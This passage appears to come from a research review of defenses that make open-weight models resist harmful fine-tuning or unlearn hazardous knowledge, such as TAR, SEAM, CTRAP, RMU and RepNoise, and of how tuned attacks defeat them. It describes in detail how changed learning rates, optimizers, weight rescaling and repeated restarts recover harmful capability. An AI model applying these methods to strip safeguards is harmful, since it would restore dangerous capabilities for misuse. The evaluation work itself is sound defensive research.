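With the new learning rate, MIMA's score was negative for all four groups. In the tests of IMMA and CLAMP, the change hardly affected the unprotected models, but it raised the immunized models' average similarity by 0.10 with IMMA and 0.13 with CLAMP. The lower scores therefore reflect a real gain for the attacker. Some protection remained, as CLAMP's 23.76 shows, but a defender would not know in advance which artists were still protected.

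The same weakness appeared outside image generation. On a vehicle-recognition task, changing the attacker's optimizer lowered the score for condition-number immunization from 35.58 to 10.09. In tests of CLAMP on three small language models, the expected attack produced harmful answers to less than 5% of requests. After Li and colleagues altered the training data, the rate was between 60% and 82%. However, the expected attack was a weak test. In one case, judging by the reported score, even the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only about 6% of requests after that attack.

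### Anticipating the changes

Li and colleagues also tried to prepare the defenses for the altered attacks. They first trained IMMA with five different captions for each artist's pictures, all containing the artist's name. The expected attack still failed, but captions that described the style without the name reduced the score from 15.23 to 4.41 for Thomas Kinkade and by large amounts for the other four artists. Much of the protection seems to have depended on the name. An analysis of the weights found that IMMA had amplified the signal from the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names.

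In the second attempt, the defender knew the attacker's new learning rate and used it in the simulated attack. Even so, the average score was lower in eight of ten combinations of defense and artist than when the defender had prepared for the wrong rate. For CLAMP and Kelly McKernan, for example, it fell from 28.60 to 16.28. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but there is no sign that using the correct rate helped. So the problem can't be only that the simulated attacker differs from the real one. Some attacks may be too strong for these methods even when the defender knows the settings.

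TAR's successful repair shows that anticipating attacks can work in some cases. Li and colleagues did not test TAR, and their experiments used image models and small language models, so their results do not show how well a large language model trained against many different attackers would resist attack.

### Making harmful training destroy the model

A defender can also let the attack proceed and try to make it ruin the model. TAR does this to some extent. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too. They consider this acceptable because preserving general ability is up to the attacker, but they warn that a legitimate user whose data happens to contain hazardous text could end up with a poor model.

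SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, makes collapse an explicit goal. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on benign ones. A small harmful training step with learning rate η changes the benign loss by approximately

ΔL_benign ≈ −η g_h · g_b = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_h, g_b)

If the cosine is negative, the harmful step raises the benign loss, so the model gets worse at everything else as it learns the harmful task. SEAM therefore minimizes

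L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_b)

L_unlearn raises the harmful loss at release, so the attacker needs more fine-tuning, which damages the model more. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests and helps keep it stable. Minimizing the cosine exactly would again require the Hessian, so SEAM estimates the Hessian's effect by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

Wang and colleagues protected Llama-2-7b and attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. In one test, the attack used categories of harm that the defense had not covered. Each cell below gives the harmfulness score, followed by average accuracy on four general benchmarks:

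| Learning rate | Unprotected | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

At the highest rate, the protected model lost about half of its general accuracy. When the researchers removed the cosine term, attacks left general accuracy largely intact, so that term causes the collapse. But at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack failed even though the model lost only three points of accuracy. The other two terms probably explain this failure, since collapse can't. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general accuracy exceeds 30, so the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded.

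Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue for collapse because selective unlearning leaves the model's general ability to learn intact. In their tests, models protected with RepNoise or NPO were about as harmful as an unprotected one after 400 steps. CTRAP looks ahead by one simulated harmful step:

min_θ L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α ∇L_harm(θ))

L_align is the ordinary training loss for safe and helpful answers. L_collapse is low when the model predicts the same fixed token, such as "error", whatever the preceding text. The released model should work normally but move toward producing only that token when someone trains it on harmful data. Training on harmless data should not trigger this collapse. Since CTRAP simulates only one training step, it relies on later steps continuing in roughly the same direction.

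### Collapse and the option to start again

Within a single run, collapse is a stronger obstacle than slowness because more training steps do not overcome it, which is also true of the divergence that SpecDef causes. Wang and colleagues also found that a destroyed SEAM model is extremely hard to restore.

An attacker with the released weights does not have to restore it, however. They can delete the ruined copy and start again from the original file with other data or settings. They can also test general ability during training and stop before it falls too far. The loss from a failed attempt is the cost of that run, which should be very small for 250 steps, going by Casper and colleagues' estimate. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

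1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 0.2 probability of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. This applies to TAR too, since variation between runs helps anyone who can repeat the attack. Collapse keeps its advantage only if nearly every attack an informed person would try leads to it. SEAM makes the two gradients oppose each other near the released weights, but nothing guarantees that they stay opposed along every path away from those weights. Wang and colleagues tested a few attacks adapted to SEAM, but not attacks designed to preserve the model's general ability, which they leave to future work.

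Restarting is harder when a company offers fine-tuning only as a service, the setting Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for. A customer can submit another dataset after a failure, but the provider chooses the optimizer and learning rate and can refuse further attempts.

Making fine-tuning fail does not block every way to misuse an open-weight model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that models protected with TAR or SEAM still contain harmful knowledge that people can reach without fine-tuning.

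## Whether removal methods remove information or only slow relearning

The published results for RMU, RepNoise and TAR are hard to compare because each method's developers chose their own attack. In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues ran the same attack on ten published defenses, including several of the unlearning methods described above and the strong-filter model from *Deep Ignorance*. They then varied the attack to find out why some defended models relearned slowly.

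### One attack on ten defenses

The researchers divided the WMDP-Bio questions into 1,020 for the attacker and 255 for testing. The attack fine-tuned all the weights with the Adam optimizer on six questions per step, for up to 510 steps, or three passes through the 1,020 questions. As in the SpecDef tests, a run ended early if accuracy on the test questions passed 60% or perplexity doubled. They repeated each attack three times at each of five learning rates. All the defended models were public releases, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain a poor result.

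These are the average numbers of steps to reach 60% at the two highest learning rates:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| Representation rerouting | 25% | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Strong filter | 41% | not reached in 510 (48%) | 126 |

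At the highest learning rate, every model passed 60% before the attack had gone through its questions once. The small differences in how many steps the models took deserve little weight, because the researchers checked progress only every ten steps. The ordinary model had passed by the first check and may have needed fewer than ten. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 51 steps, a tenth of the planned run, so the fastest models passed 60% before it reached its peak.

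### What reaching 60% proves

The filtered model also reached 60%, although its developers had kept most of the hazardous material out of its training data. Reaching that threshold therefore does not prove that a model had retained the knowledge.

The ordinary Llama model's results support the same conclusion. Nobody had removed anything from it, yet it scored 48% before training (51% according to an appendix) and 60% after. It must have learned something from the attacker's questions that helped with the test questions, even if only how to handle the format.

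According to the appendix, the attacker's questions and the test questions did not overlap. But they came from the same benchmark, and Rosati and colleagues do not describe trying to separate related questions. Deeb and Roger had to remove such questions from WMDP before using it. If one question asks which family a virus belongs to and another depends on the answer, training on the first can help with the second. A model can also learn habits unrelated to biology. Choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the filtered model could have gained about five points from that habit alone.

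A score of 60% can therefore combine knowledge from the weights, knowledge from the attacker's questions and skill at multiple-choice tests. The score is also noisy. With 255 questions, the standard error is about three points, so a model whose true accuracy is 57% could pass one of the checks by luck.

### Distance from the two baselines

Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a measure of removal because it usually lacks a reliable baseline. The shared comparison has two rough baselines, the ordinary model at 10 steps and the filtered one at 126. RMU moved the model 11% of the way from the first to the second, RepNoise 20% and TAR 48%. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences, the figures are 33%, 47% and 74%. Neither scale is clearly preferable, but RMU and RepNoise are closer to the ordinary model on both.

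The starting scores also suggest that RMU did not remove the knowledge. The RMU model went from 26% to 65% after about 140 questions. The filtered model started higher, at 41%, but needed about 760 questions to reach 62%. If 140 questions were enough to teach the subject to a model that lacked the knowledge, the filtered model should have needed far fewer than 760.

However, the filtered model is smaller than Llama, comes from a different model family and has had much less training, so it may learn more slowly anyway. Rosati and colleagues note that even its unfiltered counterpart learns effectively only at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or above, whereas Llama learns at 10⁻⁶. Some of the gap between 10 and 126 steps must therefore come from the type of model rather than the filtering. The unfiltered counterpart would have been the right baseline, but the comparison gives no step count for it.

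In their paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart and found that rescaling reversed which one relearned faster. The attack used plain gradient descent with four questions per step. After 293 steps, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% on 100 test questions and the filtered one 45.3%. The two models differed less in how quickly they learned the attacker's own questions.

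Rescaling narrowed the gap. The researchers multiplied one set of attention weights, the queries, by α and divided another, the keys, by α. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to leaving the weights alone and giving each set its own learning rate:

η_query = η / α²  and  η_key = η α²

With α = 8, the keys learn at 64 times the normal rate and the queries at 1/64 of it. The filtered model then reached 54.0% on the test questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model with α = 1/24 to slow its learning lowered its score to 42.7%.

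The researchers go further than their results support when they conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once parameterization is taken into account. The filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, even though only the filtered model had been helped by rescaling. An attacker would look for the best rescaling of either model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. However, with 100 test questions and three runs, a six-point difference is too small to show that filtering helps.

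### When a defended model relearns more slowly than a never-trained one

Comparison with a well-matched baseline can still give misleading results if the attack is poorly tuned. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with models retrained from scratch without the forgotten material. After 50 steps of relearning on 20 examples, the unlearned models of handwritten digits had recovered less than the retrained model, while the unlearned models of celebrity faces had all recovered more. Each result comes from a single run. The digit result suggests that less recovery does not always mean more complete removal, because the retrained model had never seen the forgotten digits.

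The BERT-Tiny experiment had a similar result. Over three runs, the scrubbed model took an average of 252 steps to relearn its task, more than three times as long as a pretrained model that had never learned it. Yet the one scrubbed model that the researchers rescaled was faster than the never-trained one. Scrubbing had made the task slow to relearn without making it hard to recover. (The two models were not perfectly matched, because the never-trained one was much worse at the tasks the scrubbed one was supposed to keep.)

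Rosati and colleagues also built a case in which the amount of information is known exactly. They added a small trainable part to a frozen language model. The part's output was zero for every input, so it contained no information about the correct label. They then multiplied the signals entering that part by a factor s and trained it to sort news articles into four categories.

| Factor s | Median steps to 70% accuracy |
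|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | not reached in 500 |

The starting outputs were identical in every case. Multiplying the learning rate by 1/s² exactly cancels the slowdown, so an attacker who tried higher rates would face no extra resistance at any of these settings.

### Ordinary weights and tiny gradients

Rosati and colleagues first tested whether the defenses in the shared comparison inflate the singular values of the weight matrices, as SpecDef does. None did. Their singular values closely matched those of the ordinary Llama model, and none exceeded about 15. Many of these defenses use standard training with a term that preserves general performance, which would discourage extreme weights.

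This rules out one form of obstruction but says nothing about removal. Two models with very different knowledge can have similar singular values.

The defended models' gradients were often larger than the ordinary model's at the start of an attack. But in runs where the defense held, the gradients of models defended with RepNoise, NPO and gradient difference became tiny, and the loss stopped falling. Nguyen and colleagues try to create this kind of plateau deliberately with BECON.

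Rosati and colleagues propose that the defenses change how signals align with the weights, rather than the size of the weights. Suppose a matrix multiplies signals by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. If a defense turns the signals from harmful text toward the second direction, the loss on that text becomes nearly flat, although the matrix has not changed. Training on other text can proceed normally, which would explain why a RepNoise model can still learn harmless tasks. The researchers inferred this mechanism from the pattern of results and did not measure the alignment directly.

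The optimizer might also contribute. Adam divides its updates by a running average of past gradient sizes, which at these settings covers roughly the whole attack. Uniformly small gradients should therefore not slow it much, but if gradients start out large and then shrink, the average still reflects the large ones and Adam's steps become very small. The attack clipped the largest gradients, which would limit this effect, but the experiments do not show how much of it remained.

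### Sharpening the curvature

If flatness was protecting the models, sharpening the curvature should remove the protection. To test this, the researchers used SpecDef as an attack. They applied it to 20 layers of each defended model with a factor of 10, far below the level that makes training diverge, and then fine-tuned as before.

The paper does not give the learning rate for this test, but the results without the change closely match those at 10⁻⁶ in the main comparison. The last column repeats the main results at 10⁻⁵, which came from unaltered models.

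| Model | Unaltered, probably 10⁻⁶ | Curvature factor 10 | Unaltered, 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| RMU | not reached in 510 (57%) | 23 | 30 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 (46%) | 26 | 30 |
| NPO | not reached in 510 (55%) | 73 | 40 |
| Gradient difference | not reached in 510 (41%) | 196 | 70 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 (30%) | 70, average score 51%, some runs diverged | 66 |

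The results for RMU and RepNoise suggest obstruction. The rescaling is reversible and adds no biological knowledge to the weights, and the attacker's questions stayed the same, so whatever allowed the models to pass 60% in 23 or 26 steps must already have been in the weights or the questions. Both models also finished with almost the same score as the ordinary model, despite starting much lower. If RMU or RepNoise had erased most of the relevant knowledge, the models should still have been well behind after the attacker removed the obstacle.

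RepNoise also failed when the attack trained the model to produce harmful answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model's harmfulness score was only 0.10 after 2,597 steps. After SpecDef enlarged singular values in five layers by a factor of 1,000, the score reached 0.71 in 40 steps, and perplexity did not double in any run. Most of the delay therefore came from how the model responded to training. The result does not show whether any facts survived, because the attacker's examples show the model how to comply.

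The curvature change did not clearly overcome TAR. The average score with TAR was 51%, and at least one run diverged. The model treated with gradient difference still learned about ten times more slowly than the ordinary model. Both methods may have removed some knowledge, or they may obstruct training in a way that this change does not undo.

### A higher learning rate as the explanation

A simpler explanation for the faster relearning may be that the curvature change worked mainly by making the attacker's steps larger. In the last column of the table, raising the learning rate tenfold had about the same effect on RMU, RepNoise and the ordinary model as multiplying the singular values by 10. This would be expected if the product of SpecDef's factor and the learning rate determines how far each Adam step moves the model, as the earlier experiments with image generators suggested.

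The higher learning rate worked better than the curvature change for both NPO (40 steps against 73) and gradient difference (70 against 196). The opposite result would have been more likely if these methods depended on a special flatness that sharpening destroys.

This weakens the case for the alignment mechanism but does not help the case for removal, since neither larger steps nor sharper curvature can supply missing facts. Either way, the slow relearning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ depended on the attacker's settings. But faster relearning after a change of settings does not prove that a model had kept the knowledge, because the filtered model also failed at 10⁻⁵ and succeeded at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The stronger evidence that RMU and RepNoise kept the knowledge is how close they came to the ordinary model under the better attacks.

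### Other optimizers

Rosati and colleagues also attacked the defended models with Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, the optimizers they had tried against SpecDef. They report that Sophia and AdaHessian were often more effective than Adam. Sophia's advantage depended on the defense. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, attacking RMU took 46 steps with Sophia and 40 with Adam, and attacking RepNoise took 40 with either. Sophia was faster against TAR, taking 86 steps instead of 126, and against gradient difference, taking 73 instead of an average of 223.

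AdaHessian provides better evidence for flat curvature. It estimates the curvature for each weight and takes larger steps where the loss is flatter. These results are for a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with both optimizers:

| Model | Adam | AdaHessian |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 93 | 146 |
| RMU | not reached in 510 | 183 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 65 |
| Gradient difference | not reached in 510 | average of 553, some runs fell short |
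| TAR | not reached in 510 | diverged after 110 |

AdaHessian made the models defended with RMU and RepNoise learn much faster, but it slowed the ordinary model. A general increase in step size would have sped up the ordinary model too. The result therefore fits the idea that these two defenses flatten the harmful loss, although the evidence comes from only a few runs.

The model treated with RepNoise started with a lower score than the ordinary model but relearned in less than half the time. RepNoise is very unlikely to have added knowledge of hazardous biology, so this is another case where relearning speed does not reflect how much the model knew.

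Muon was slow against every model. At its most effective learning rate, it took 190 steps on the ordinary model and 410 on RepNoise, and it had not succeeded against NPO or gradient difference after 765 steps. An evaluator who used only Muon would have judged several of these defenses to be much stronger than they are.

### Noisy gradients and the filtered model

A defense could also slow relearning by making gradients noisy. Each training step uses only a few examples, and if their gradients point in very different directions, the updates partly cancel out. Averaging over more examples should then speed up relearning. Rosati and colleagues tried batches of 64 and also combined the gradients from ten batches before each update. Neither change made much difference to most of the defenses, so noise is probably not the main cause of their resistance.

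The filtered model was the exception. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it had failed to reach 60% in 510 steps, but with batches of 16 and gradients combined over ten batches, it passed 60% in about 200 steps. The researchers suggest that filtering may have obscured the gradients for the harmful task.

The improvement could simply come from more practice on the same questions, especially since some of them share facts with the test questions. If each of those steps used all 160 examples, the attack processed about 32,000, or more than 30 passes through the 1,020 questions, compared with 3,060 examples in the standard attack. The filtered model also reached 60% without larger batches when the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵, so noisy gradients can't have been a serious barrier. The researchers say that curvature-aware optimizers also overcame the filtered model easily, but they give no figures.

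None of this means that the filtered model secretly contained the missing biology, since the attack supplied biology questions with their answers.

Experiments by Lee and colleagues with Korean and arithmetic also provide evidence against RepNoise. The never-trained model had the same design as the others, so the comparison was properly matched. RepNoise lost much of its protection as the attack grew from 40 steps to 500, as did sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the unlearned model to be less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

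### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would combine held-out facts, matched baselines and a tuned attack:

1. Train two models in the same way, except that the training data for one of them leaves out a set of independent facts. The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* come close to such a pair, although the filter was imperfect.
2. Apply the defense to a copy of each model. The never-trained copy has no target facts to lose, so if it learns those facts more slowly than before, the defense must be obstructing training.
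3. Fine-tune all four models on some of the facts, using a range of learning rates, optimizers and rescalings that preserve the outputs. Continue until each model has learned the attacker's facts, and choose the best settings with a separate group of facts.
4. Compare the models' accuracy on the remaining facts, which the attack never supplied.

If the defense removed the facts, the defended model should do no better on the remaining facts than the never-trained model, however well the attacker tunes the attack. If it only obstructed training, a good enough attack should make the defended model do as well as the ordinary one. A result in between would suggest partial removal or an attack that was still too weak. The number of steps needed to learn the attacker's own facts would measure obstruction separately.

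In Deeb and Roger's held-out test of RepNoise, the defended model recovered as much as the original. The test had no never-trained baseline, but the equal recovery makes it unlikely that RepNoise removed the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did not test TAR, which was the slowest of the defended Llama models at the highest rate in the shared comparison. It is unknown how much of that slowness reflects missing knowledge.
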